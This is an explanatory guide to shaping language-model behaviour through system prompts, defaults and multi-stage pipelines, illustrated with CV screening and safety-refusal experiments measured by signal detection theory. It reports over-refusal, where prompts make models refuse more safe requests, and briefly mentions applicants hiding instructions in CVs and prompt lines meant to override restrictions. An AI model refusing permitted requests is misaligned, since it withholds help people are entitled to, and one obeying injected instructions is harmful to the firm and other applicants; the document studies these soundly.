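# Prompts, system messages and task decomposition as means of shaping language model behaviour

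## What a builder can decide, and what bias and reliability mean

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Most companies that build products on such models, from customer-service assistants to tools that screen job applications, never retrain them and instead steer them with text. A builder writes standing instructions, called the system prompt or system message, which the application places before what the user types. The user's request is called the user message. The builder can also wrap the model in ordinary program code, or split one task into several model calls, which engineers call task decomposition.

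Each of these is a choice about how the system should behave, and a builder can make it explicitly or leave it to the model. Writing an explicit instruction is sometimes safer, but it can also replace one kind of error with another, or move an unwanted tendency from one part of the system to another. Telling these cases apart requires some vocabulary and a rough picture of what a model does with the text it receives.

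### From text to output

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Write $s$ for the system prompt, $u$ for the user message and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the output. Then

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{system prompt}, \text{user message}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid s, u, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

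where the vertical bar means "given". Both $s$ and $u$ stand in every factor of the product, so no part of a prompt acts on one aspect of the output alone. A builder who changes a word about tone may also change which facts the model picks out, and once an early token comes out differently, all the later ones follow from a different text. Many edits have small effects, but the formula offers no way of knowing beforehand which ones. A setting called temperature governs the picking: at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it sometimes takes a less probable one.

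The formula treats a whole conversation as one piece of text, which is how the model receives it. An application stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used library for running models, a template then converts the list into a single sequence, with special tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to. These markers are conventions that vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers, and either model performs far worse with the wrong set. If the sequence lacks the marker that opens an assistant message, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

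Role names differ between providers. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, lists five: system for messages that OpenAI adds, developer for messages from the application's builder, user for end users' input and other data, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for results from programs that the model calls (OpenAI, 2025). The builder's standing instructions therefore go in the developer message. OpenAI's guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models describes this message as what people usually call the system prompt. The roles also have an order of authority, called the instruction hierarchy, for settling conflicts.

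A model has to be trained to act on a message because it is labelled "system", since learning to predict text does not teach this. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, points out that after pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict an enormous body of text, it completes text and does not follow instructions. Given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions. Developers therefore continue with instruction tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good answers, and usually add training on people's preferences between answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that instruction tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers from which it computes its probabilities, whereas putting examples in a prompt does not. *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's account of building its own model, reports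 using instruction tuning to teach the meaning of the system, user and assistant roles explicitly. An instruction in a system prompt thus works through a learned tendency, which should hold best in situations that resemble the training examples and is not guaranteed elsewhere.

### Four decisions, and a firm that screens CVs

A simple screen for job applications illustrates the choices a builder makes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran the same prompt on fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The system message tells the model to act as an HR hiring manager and asks whether to advance a candidate to a phone call, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply. The user message gives the posting's firm, job title, location and date, then the candidate's profile, then a reminder to answer in one word. A script searches each reply for the first "yes" or "no" and discards replies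 with neither.

The builder chose the wording of that prompt, including a yes-or-no question instead of, say, a score out of 100. The builder also chose to put the task in the system message, the candidate's data in the user message, and the format rule in both. The script enforces the format in code by rejecting any malformed reply, whatever the prompt achieved. Making the whole judgement in one call is also a decision about how to divide the task into stages, even if it wasn't made deliberately.

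In a larger system, a firm might use a model to screen several hundred CVs for a post. In the extraction stage, the model reads each CV and fills in a record of the applicant's experience and qualifications. In the scoring stage, a new call takes the record and returns a score from 0 to 100. In the ranking stage, a final call puts the applicants in order, and a recruiter reads the list from the top. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes earlier screening systems with separate extractor, evaluator and summariser components. A hand-off is whatever one stage passes to the next, so here the scoring stage receives the record but not the CV.

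The firm also has to say what the stages are for. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, describe an architecture for such systems in which the organisation specifies job requirements, screening rules (how the assessments determine who goes forward) and permissions (who may change a rule or grant an exception). The text of a CV counts only as evidence and is not allowed to change a rule, which matters because some applicants hide instructions to the model in their CVs.

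### Leaving an instruction out

The one-word screen described above has no target for how many candidates should advance, and its system message includes no instruction for candidates who have the right experience from the wrong industry. The model still returns a "yes" or a "no". A model's default is what it does when nobody has specified the choice, so omitting an instruction leaves the choice to the default.

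Providers set some defaults deliberately. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a default the assistant's "best guess" where neither user nor developer has stated a preference. The Model Spec itself gives the example of a request for code, where the user might want a detailed explanation or just a program that runs. OpenAI argues that settling such questions in advance makes behaviour more predictable than working them out each time. But no provider has written a default for a particular firm's view of career changers, so the default there is whatever resulted from training.

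In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably models meet requirements by default. They gathered 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions), wrote prompts that each stated half of a task's requirements, and checked the outputs against both the stated and the unstated ones. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did much better on format requirements (70.7%) than on conditional ones, such as a warning about bad weather (22.9%). This is a problem for a CV screen, where the hard cases are conditional, such as a foreign degree or a lapsed licence.

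Defaults were also unstable. The rate at which models met unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as the rate for stated ones, and drops of more than 20% after a model update were almost twice as common. One 2024 update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt didn't ask for it. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones met more unstated requirements, so current models probably do better than 41.1%. There is less reason to expect that the instability has gone, because every new version brings new training and possibly new defaults.

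People leave details out of instructions more often than they think. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which annotators had to convey a fully specified instruction through a chat window. They conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

### Intended and actual behaviour

A builder who writes an instruction decides what the system should do, but the system may behave differently, even if the builder also trained the model. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully match its Model Spec because training may lag behind the document, may accidentally teach the wrong thing, cannot cover every situation, and may generalise in unintended ways. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) separates the people who make each layer of a system, from training data to system prompt, from the behaviour they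 intend and the behaviour that results. One of its examples is C4, a body of web text for training models. C4's makers filtered it to remove harmful content, but the filter also removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ people.

A reader of a system prompt therefore learns at most what was intended. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (*Prompt Governance?*, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found contradictory claims about nearly everything these instructions are supposed to achieve, including stability, safety and better performance. They argue that policies relying on such instructions assume that one can infer the intent from the text and then predict the behaviour from it. On their reading of the evidence, neither assumption reliably holds.

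### Variation, bias and reliability

When actual behaviour departs from what the builder wanted, the departure can take several forms, and they call for different remedies. Suppose an applicant's record, under the firm's own rules, deserves a score of $q$. The score that the model returns is

$$\text{score} = q + b + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random variation, which varies between runs and averages to zero. The firm can reduce it by taking the mean of $n$ independent runs, which divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$. The term $b$ is bias, a systematic tendency towards some outputs, which averaging does not change.

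In principle, temperature 0 removes all random variation, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* treats its outputs at that setting as deterministic. Roy and colleagues also used temperature 0 but called each model 20 times per CV to allow for differences between calls. Repeating calls is the better practice, because a single call cannot show whether a second would give the same result.

A bias need not involve a social group. If $b$ is 5 points for everyone, the ranking stays the same, but too many applicants clear a fixed cutoff. If $b$ depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the CVs, the ranking changes too. Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of CVs in both orders. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. When the stronger CV came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time.

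Social bias is the case in which $b$ treats or portrays groups of people differently without good reason. The same researchers put surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes on some CVs and other surnames on otherwise identical ones, and found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting. Some individual scores still differed widely. In one case, the applicant with the Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname scored 55 and the other scored 78. In another, with a different model and job, the applicant with the Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname scored 23 points higher. Gaps in both directions look more like variation than bias against a group, but they still disadvantage the applicant who gets the lower score.

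All of this assumes a standard $q$ from which the score deviates. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that people who discuss bias usually don't state what it is relative to, and they cite a review in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition. They also reject the term for language models in general use, where no outside standard exists. Nobody can say, for example, what an unbiased short story would be. Their objection is strong for general use but much weaker in hiring, where the firm's job requirements provide one standard and anti-discrimination law another. The firm still has to say which standard a claim of bias refers to.

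Reliability covers two properties that builders easily confuse. Accuracy is giving the correct output, and consistency is giving the same output when someone reruns the system or rewords the input. For a backend software job, Roy and colleagues took a CV with all the required qualifications and made a weaker version that lacked three of them and a stronger version with three extra. When asked for a yes or no, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted every version every time. It was perfectly consistent but useless as a filter for that job. Consistency is easier to measure because it doesn't require knowing the right answer, but a builder who reports only consistency can miss this kind of failure.

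Inaccuracy and social bias are also separate faults, and correcting one would not correct the other. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. It also found that models selected demographic groups at different rates, sometimes favouring historically marginalised ones.

### What an explicit choice can do

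Suppose the firm has 200 applicants, of whom 100 meet the requirements, and its system advances 80 of the qualified and 40 of the unqualified. The builder adds an instruction to advance only people whose CV documents every required qualification. (The figures are invented.)

In the better case, the system now advances 90 qualified applicants and 20 unqualified ones, so it has become better at telling the two groups apart. But the instruction might instead have made the model stricter with everyone, so that it advances 60 qualified applicants and 20 unqualified ones. Wrongful admissions have then halved, from 40 to 20, but wrongful rejections have doubled, from 20 to 40. A builder who checks only the unqualified applicants sees the same improvement in both cases. Psychologists call the ability to separate the two groups discriminability and the readiness to say yes the criterion. In the stricter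 system, only the criterion has changed. A firm with little time for interviews may want this, provided it knows that it is also rejecting more qualified applicants.

An explicit choice can also leave the bias intact and shift it to another stage. When MiniMax-M3 was asked for scores instead of a yes or no, its results did differ between versions of the software CV. The mean was 72.0 for the original, 59.5 for the version without the three requirements and 81.2 for the one with extras. So the firm could ask for scores and put a cutoff in code. Roy and colleagues computed, for each model, the cutoff that best reproduced its own yes-or-no decisions. For MiniMax-M3 that was 53, which is below the weakened CV's mean score. A firm that adopted this cutoff would have copied the model's leniency into its own code, where it would look like company policy. A cutoff of 65 would have separated the original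 from the weakened CV on their mean scores, but someone has to choose it based on the job, not the model's earlier answers.

Bias can also enter through what one stage passes to the next. In the same study, models had to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear, and the share of removed requirements they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so extraction can introduce errors. The firm's extraction stage might, for example, tend to drop part-time work, which more women than men among its applicants have done. If the builder notices lower scores for women and tells the scoring stage to give part-time experience full credit, the women's scores will hardly change, even if the scoring stage complies perfectly, because those jobs never reached the record.

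## Testing what an instruction changed

As the example of the 200 applicants shows, a new instruction can make a system stricter without making it better at telling cases apart. A useful test therefore counts both kinds of error before and after the change.

### Two error rates and two measures

Take an assistant that should refuse dangerous requests and answer all others, and a set of test requests that people have already sorted into unsafe and safe. The hit rate, $H$, is the share of unsafe requests that the assistant refuses. The false-alarm rate, $FA$, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, turns these two rates into a measure of discriminability, $d'$, and a measure of the criterion, $c$:

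$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(FA)}{2}$$

The function $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. It converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$.

The formulas follow from assuming that each request gives the assistant some amount of evidence of danger. This evidence has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for safe requests and on $d'$ for unsafe ones, and the assistant refuses whenever it exceeds a threshold $t$. Then $z(FA) = -t$ and $z(H) = d' - t$, so $z(H) - z(FA) = d'$. The criterion is $c = t - d'/2$, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the two averages. The assistant is reluctant to refuse when $c$ is positive and refuses readily when it is negative.

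This analysis applies whether or not a language model actually contains such a threshold, but it assumes that the evidence is equally spread out for safe and unsafe requests. If it isn't, moving the threshold alone will also change the computed $d'$ somewhat, so a small change in $d'$ alongside a large change in $c$ is weak evidence of better judgement.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a builder adds an instruction to refuse risky requests. $H$ rises from 0.70 to 0.84, but $FA$, measured on safe requests, also rises from 0.10 to 0.21. $d'$ was $0.524 + 1.282 = 1.81$ before the change and is $0.994 + 0.806 = 1.80$ after it, while $c$ has fallen from 0.38 to -0.09. The assistant now refuses more requests of both kinds, but it is no better at telling them apart. If $FA$ had stayed at 0.10, $d'$ would have risen to 2.28.

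The practical effect depends on how common unsafe requests are. If 50 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, the new instruction leads the model to refuse 7 more unsafe requests and about 105 more safe ones. The share of refused requests that are unsafe falls from 27% to 17%. The change is worthwhile only if answering an unsafe request is at least 15 times as bad as refusing a safe one. That may well be true if the unsafe requests are for instructions on making a weapon, but it is unlikely for a shop's assistant that should avoid discussing competitors' prices.

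The same formulas apply to the CV screen, with qualified applicants in place of unsafe requests and advancing in place of refusing. In the invented example of 200 applicants, the system started with a $d'$ of 1.09 and a $c$ of -0.29. The version that advanced 90 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants has a $d'$ of 2.12. The version that advanced 60 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants still has a $d'$ of 1.09, but its $c$ is now 0.29.

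A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite $z$, so testers often apply a log-linear correction, which estimates the hit rate from $h$ hits among $n$ unsafe requests as $H = (h + 0.5)/(n + 1)$ and the false-alarm rate in the same way. The correction also makes the maximum possible $d'$ lower in smaller tests. An assistant that makes no mistakes on 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests gets a $d'$ of about 3.6, while one that makes none on 600 and 250 gets about 6.0.

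### What system prompts changed in thirteen models

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used these measures to compare system prompts across 13 models. They wrote eight families of prompts, each with a different priority: answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification, relying on sufficient evidence, obeying higher-ranking instructions, treating quoted text as data, offering safe partial help, and analysing harmful text without acting on it.

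Each family of prompts came in three levels of clarity. In the refusal family, one vague prompt read "Be safety-first when responding." The explicit prompts specified which requests to refuse, and the prompts with a fallback also specified what to do in unclear cases, such as asking one question. Each combination of family and clarity had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts. A further condition had no system prompt.

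To analyse refusals, the researchers used 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from two public test sets. HarmBench contains harmful requests, and XSTest mixes safe requests that look dangerous with unsafe counterparts. Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, responded to all 850. Three commercial models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) responded to only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each because of the cost.

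Gupta and Tanwisuth report the size of each effect as a partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. It ranges from 0 to 1.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability ($d'$) | Effect on criterion ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

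The choice of model affected both discriminability and the criterion, $c$, far more than the choice of prompt did. The prompt family had a much larger effect on the criterion than on discriminability. Refusal prompts produced the lowest average $c$, .302, and answer-directly prompts the highest, .553. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the answer-directly prompts.

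Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. The average $c$ fell from .506 for vague prompts to .435 for explicit ones and .363 for those with a fallback, while $d'$ stayed almost level at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. A system with these average values would refuse about 75% of unsafe and 4.6% of safe requests under a vague prompt, and about 80% and 5.8% under a prompt with a fallback. Many builders would accept refusing a few more safe requests in order to refuse more unsafe ones.

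The wording of the prompts may partly explain this pattern. None of the vague prompts contains the word "refuse", but at the fallback level, seven of the eight families have at least one prompt that mentions refusing. Even the answer-directly family has one that says to refuse if a request is clearly harmful. Because the clearer prompts also mentioned refusal more often, the experiment cannot separate the effect of clarity from the effect of mentioning refusal. A fallback that told the model to answer when in doubt might have moved the criterion the other way.

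Prompt family had a small, statistically significant effect on discriminability ($d'$). The average $d'$ was 2.46 for answer-directly prompts, 2.28 for clarification prompts and 2.25 for evidence prompts. Most other differences between families were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts only outright refusals as hits. If a clarification prompt leads a model to answer a harmful request with a question instead of a refusal, the hit rate $H$ and $d'$ both fall, even though the model has not helped anyone do harm.

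For this reason, Gupta and Tanwisuth also sorted about 2.4 million responses into six kinds of behaviour and added a third test set about conflicting instructions. Prompts usually increased the behaviour they were meant to produce, but far from always. Refusals rose from 15.5% of responses under the other prompt families to 20.8% under refusal prompts, and clarifying questions rose from 32.3% to 47.4% under clarification prompts. Prompts to treat quoted text as data increased visible signs of doing so from 0.23% to 0.96%.

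The smallest shared set contained only 8 unsafe requests, so a single changed answer moves a commercial model's hit rate by 12.5 points under any one prompt. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the ten open-weight models alone, and again on the 28 requests that all models had answered. In both analyses, the effect on the criterion was larger than the effect on discriminability. This pattern is fairly secure for the open-weight models, but the individual scores of the three commercial models are rough.

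The labels are a bigger worry, because a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, assigned them without seeing the requests. One human rater labelled 105 responses from the commercial models, and the model's labels matched the rater's on 72 of them (68.6%). They matched on 18 of the 21 responses that the rater labelled as refusals, which is reassuring for the analysis of $H$ and $FA$. But of the 27 that the rater labelled as safe help, the model labelled only 5 the same way and another 6 as refusals. Such errors could shift $c$ for prompts that encourage partial help.

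The statistical comparison also leaves out the condition without a system prompt, so it shows how prompts differ from one another but not what a builder gains by adding one. The prompts were short statements of priority about requests that most people would recognise as harmful or harmless, so they added little to what the models had learned in training. The experiment did not test instructions that carry new information, for instance that a firm treats a lapsed licence as a missing qualification. A model can't apply that rule unless someone states it, so there is more reason to expect such instructions to improve discriminability.

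### Testing more than one wording

An instruction can pass a test on both error rates and still fail when a user phrases the request differently. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* with groups of "cousin prompts", which express a similar intent with small differences. They started from IFEval, a test set of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check. One request is for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep. Its cousins include a rephrasing, a version that asks for around 450 words, and one that also asks for blank lines between paragraphs.

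Their measure, reliable@k, gives credit for a group only if the model passes all $k$ prompts in it. Averaged over $N$ groups,

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j=1}^{k} \text{pass}_{ij}$$

where $\text{pass}_{ij}$ is 1 if the model meets the requirements of prompt $j$ in group $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $k = 10$, each group held the original request and nine cousins. Dong and colleagues ran 46 models. GPT-5 did best, but it still fell from 95.9% on the original requests to 78.4% on reliable@10. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

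Part of any such fall comes from requiring the model to pass ten prompts instead of one. A model that passed each prompt with a probability of 0.959, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures clustered in the same groups. Many of the cousins also ask for something slightly different or additional, so rewording doesn't explain the whole fall. GPT-5 passed both the original and three pure rephrasings in 90.4% of groups. When the three versions each added a compatible formatting request instead, the figure was 86.5%.

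Random variation between runs is another possible cause. Dong and colleagues checked for it in four models by running each original request ten times at temperature 1. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten reruns for 85.6% of requests, but passed all ten cousins (changed versions of the request) for only 71.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 53.0% and 34.8%. The researchers ran the cousins without random sampling, so the changed prompts caused failures that rerunning the original would not have revealed. In an earlier trial with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" words made many responses fail.

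The same researchers then changed only the system prompt, comparing each model's default with three personas, a Python-coder prompt and a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions. The personas had nothing to do with the formatting requirements, yet some lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One persona clearly hurt Qwen3-8B but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Encouraging the model to follow instructions did not help. A builder who adds a persona for its tone should therefore retest behaviour that seems unrelated to tone, using the same model as the product.

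These models date from 2025 or earlier. Reliability rose over successive generations, from 27.9% for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 78.4% for GPT-5, so current models probably score higher. The gap between passing once and passing every version is likely to be smaller now, but a builder can only find out by testing.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Researchers disagree about how much rewording alone matters. The concern became prominent with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), in which Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested LLaMA-2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the task and examples fixed, varied only the formatting, and found that accuracy could differ widely between formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews later work, cites a gap of 45 points between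 the best and worst prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat.

In the 2023 work, the spread was larger still when the researchers required the output to begin with the exact text of the expected answer. A format can change how the model writes its answer without changing which answer it chooses, and a strict matching rule will count that as an error.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the reported sensitivity. They gave seven models questions from six test sets, each in 12 templates, and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, rather than scoring a written answer. The alternative lets the model write its answer and has a second model judge whether that answer means the same as the correct one.

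On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional rule-based scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable. But the two methods gave similarly stable results on a set of mathematics problems, where the conventional scoring could recognise equivalent expressions.

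*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) adds support with a different method, which scores each answer option by the most favourable of several paraphrases. This removes some of the advantage of an option that happens to use familiar wording. With this scoring, gaps between versions of the same test shrank by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the science questions. The change was in the same direction for four open-weight models with 70 to 120 billion parameters.

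Much of the early alarm, then, was about scoring. But a model can have stable average accuracy without getting the same questions right each time. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test set under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 73% of questions overall, and 52% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They take this as further evidence that templates matter little. That is a fair conclusion for ranking models but not for screening CVs, because the number of correct decisions could stay constant while the decisions for more than a quarter of applicants depended on the template.

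Results for newer models are similarly mixed. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice test sets without changing their meaning, and recorded how far accuracy fell under the worst version of each kind of change. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by about a point or less for seven of the eight models in their main comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.4 points. The eighth, GPT-5, lost 5.7 points, though they ran it with minimal reasoning. Typos and irregular spacing lowered every model's accuracy by between 6 and 9 points. These results may understate the effect of paraphrasing, since another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions.

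Romanou and colleagues also separated hard questions from unstable ones. If a model answers question $i$ correctly under a share $p_i$ of the versions, the total variance in correctness splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{mean of } p_i(1 - p_i)$$

The first part reflects some questions being harder than others. The second is zero if the model answers each question correctly in every version or in none, and it grows as more answers switch between right and wrong across versions. For some models it made up as much as half of the total. Each version ran only once, so this part also includes random variation between runs, and the changes themselves caused at most half of the total.

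The results suggest that paraphrasing a clear question rarely shifts a recent model's overall accuracy by much, though its answers to individual hard questions still change fairly often. Careless typing is a larger problem than careful rewording, and a test that includes only the builder's own well-edited examples will miss it.

### A short test procedure

The following procedure suits a single instruction, such as one that tells the CV screen to advance only applicants who document every required qualification.

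1. Fix the test items before changing the prompt. People who know the firm's rules label each case, and the set includes borderline cases of both kinds as well as ordinary ones. If one kind is rare, the builder should collect extra examples of it, since $H$ and $FA$ do not depend on the mix, and use the real proportions later to estimate consequences. With 100 cases of each kind and error rates like those in the refusal example, the standard error of $d'$ is about 0.2, so a smaller gain may be chance.

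2. Write at least three paraphrases of the instruction and check that they mean the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a careful version of this check for questions such as whether to attend first to a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when both are out in the rain. Two judges had to accept each rewrite, and each model answered it four times. Across 262 matched questions, four models showed no statistically reliable shift. The result covers only the rewrites tested, and other wordings could still have an effect.

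3. Run the same items with no system prompt, with the old prompt and with each paraphrase of the new one. The first comparison shows what the model does by default, and the second shows what the change added. Since unrelated personas can alter results, a harmless prompt of similar length makes a useful further control. For a long prompt, removing one line at a time (ablation) extends the same test.

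4. Repeat each call several times and keep the full outputs. Someone should read a sample, especially the replies that the scoring script rejected. A script that searches for "yes" or "no" will discard a reply that says "I would advance this candidate", and a new instruction that makes such replies more common will look like a change in judgement.

5. Report $H$, $FA$, $d'$ and $c$ for every version, along with the number of cases whose outcome switched. Where the system has several stages, these figures describe only the final result, and tracing a difference between groups to its source takes measurements at each stage.

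If $d'$ rises under all the paraphrases, and by more than chance would explain, the instruction has made the system better at the task. If only $c$ changes, the builder has to decide whether the new balance of errors is suitable, given how harmful each kind of error is and how often each kind of case occurs in real use. If the paraphrases differ from one another as much as they differ from the old prompt, the test has measured the effect of the wording more than the effect of the instruction.

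## Choosing the words of an instruction

A test can compare two versions of an instruction, but somebody has to write them first. The CV screen might start with this one:

> You are a seasoned HR manager. Pick strong candidates and be fair to career changers.

These sentences assign an occupation and name two aims. They don't define a strong candidate, and "fair" could mean ignoring a candidate's former industry or giving extra credit for changing industries. The builder can settle these points one at a time, though the evidence is much better for some choices than others.

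### Naming an aim or stating conditions

An instruction can state an aim, which describes a result such as fairness, or a condition, which describes a kind of case and what to do with it. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on aims as part of a wider comparison. The researchers assembled 10,000 short lines of ten kinds, most of them written by a language model, and combined them at random into 1,000 system prompts. With these prompts, three open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions on academic subjects, mathematics and moral judgement in five languages. A regression estimated how each kind of line affected average accuracy and consistency, meaning the share of questions that received the same answer in every language.

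| Kind of line | Example | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's think step by step." | +0.026 | +0.029 |
| Emotion | "This is important to my career." | +0.021 | +0.032 |
| Scenario | A $200 tip for a correct answer | +0.012 | +0.020 |
| Good quality | "You are an empathetic assistant." | not significant | not significant |
| Safety | "Avoid stereotyping" | not significant | not significant |
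| Role | "You are a mathematician." | -0.015 | -0.030 |
| Behaviour | "Ask follow-up questions before answering." | -0.021 | -0.027 |
| Style | "Write a humorous answer." | -0.047 | -0.049 |

Lines about switching between languages did worst, and lines meant to override the model's restrictions had no significant effect on either measure. Naming a good quality made no detectable difference, which suggests that "be fair" may not help either. But the lines were combined at random and tested on exam-style questions, so a line asking for humour could be applied to a mathematics problem. The regression measures only the average effect of each kind of line, so a well-chosen line may still be useful.

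Conditions have a clearer advantage when they carry information that the model lacks. Yang and colleagues found that models rarely met conditional requirements that the prompt left out, so these are the requirements most worth writing down. An aim tends to fail through inconsistency, with similar CVs getting different answers because the model fills in the meaning each time. A condition is more likely to fail through rigidity. If the firm requires "three years in retail", the model may reject someone who did the same work in a hospital shop. The first rewrite therefore says what counts:

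> Answer "yes" if the CV documents every qualification listed below, and "no" otherwise. Experience from another industry counts if the CV describes the same tasks.

### Adding a fallback for doubtful cases

Under these conditions, the model must still answer yes or no when a CV mentions a required licence but doesn't show whether it is current. A fallback gives the model a third option, such as referring the case to a recruiter. The fallback's content matters, since the ones Gupta and Tanwisuth tested mostly mentioned refusal and made models refuse more often.

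Zhang and colleagues placed the line "If you are unsure, say 'I don't know'" in their safety category, which had no significant effect on accuracy or consistency. This is weak evidence against such fallback instructions, because the category also contains lines on quite different matters, and a test that counts only correct answers scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

Whether a referral is worthwhile depends on costs. If a wrong decision costs $e$, a referral costs $r$, and the model would be wrong with probability $p$, the firm should refer the case when

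$$p \times e > r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{r}{e}$$

With an invented cost of £3 for a recruiter's time and £60 for a wrong decision, the firm should refer any case with more than a 5% chance of error. "If unsure" leaves that threshold to the model. The builder can instead find out which kinds of CV produce more errors than the threshold allows, and name them:

> If the CV names a required licence but gives no expiry date, answer "refer".

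A fallback fails when the model hardly uses it or uses it far too often. Long inputs can cause overuse. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave models an invented encyclopedia and asked questions with a false premise, for example whether a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text said 412,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer when the text was about 2,000 tokens long, but declined 89.6% of the time at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 15.4% at 2,000 tokens to 78.8% at 512,000. A single CV is much shorter, but a builder who puts hundreds into one call should check the referral rate at the input length the system will actually use.

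### Giving a rule or a reason

Giving the reason for a rule can help the model with cases that the rule's author didn't foresee, but it can also give the model arguments to defend a bad decision. *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* (Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studied leading remarks and tried stated principles as a remedy.

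The study used pairs of two-option software-engineering dilemmas. Both versions of a dilemma had the same logic, which the benchmark's makers had checked with a formal reasoning program. One version also contained a leading remark, for example that an option was popular or had worked before. *Bias sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which the model gave different answers to the two versions. Six inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the dilemmas with various added instructions.

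| Added instruction | Bias sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| None | 12.9% |
| Warning against cognitive bias | 10.3% |
| Persona of an unbiased engineer | 10.2% |
| Warning and persona together | 8.3% |
| Principles taken from the formal version of the dilemma | 7.6% |
| State the relevant best practices, then use them to justify the decision | 7.2% |
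| Best practices and warning together | 6.3% |

The warning states an aim, and it had less effect than the principles did. Even combined with the persona, it did not significantly reduce any single type of bias. Asking for best practices together with the warning roughly halved sensitivity overall, with significant reductions for six of the eight types. On the hardest quarter of the dilemmas, though, the fall from 17.0% to 12.2% was not significant.

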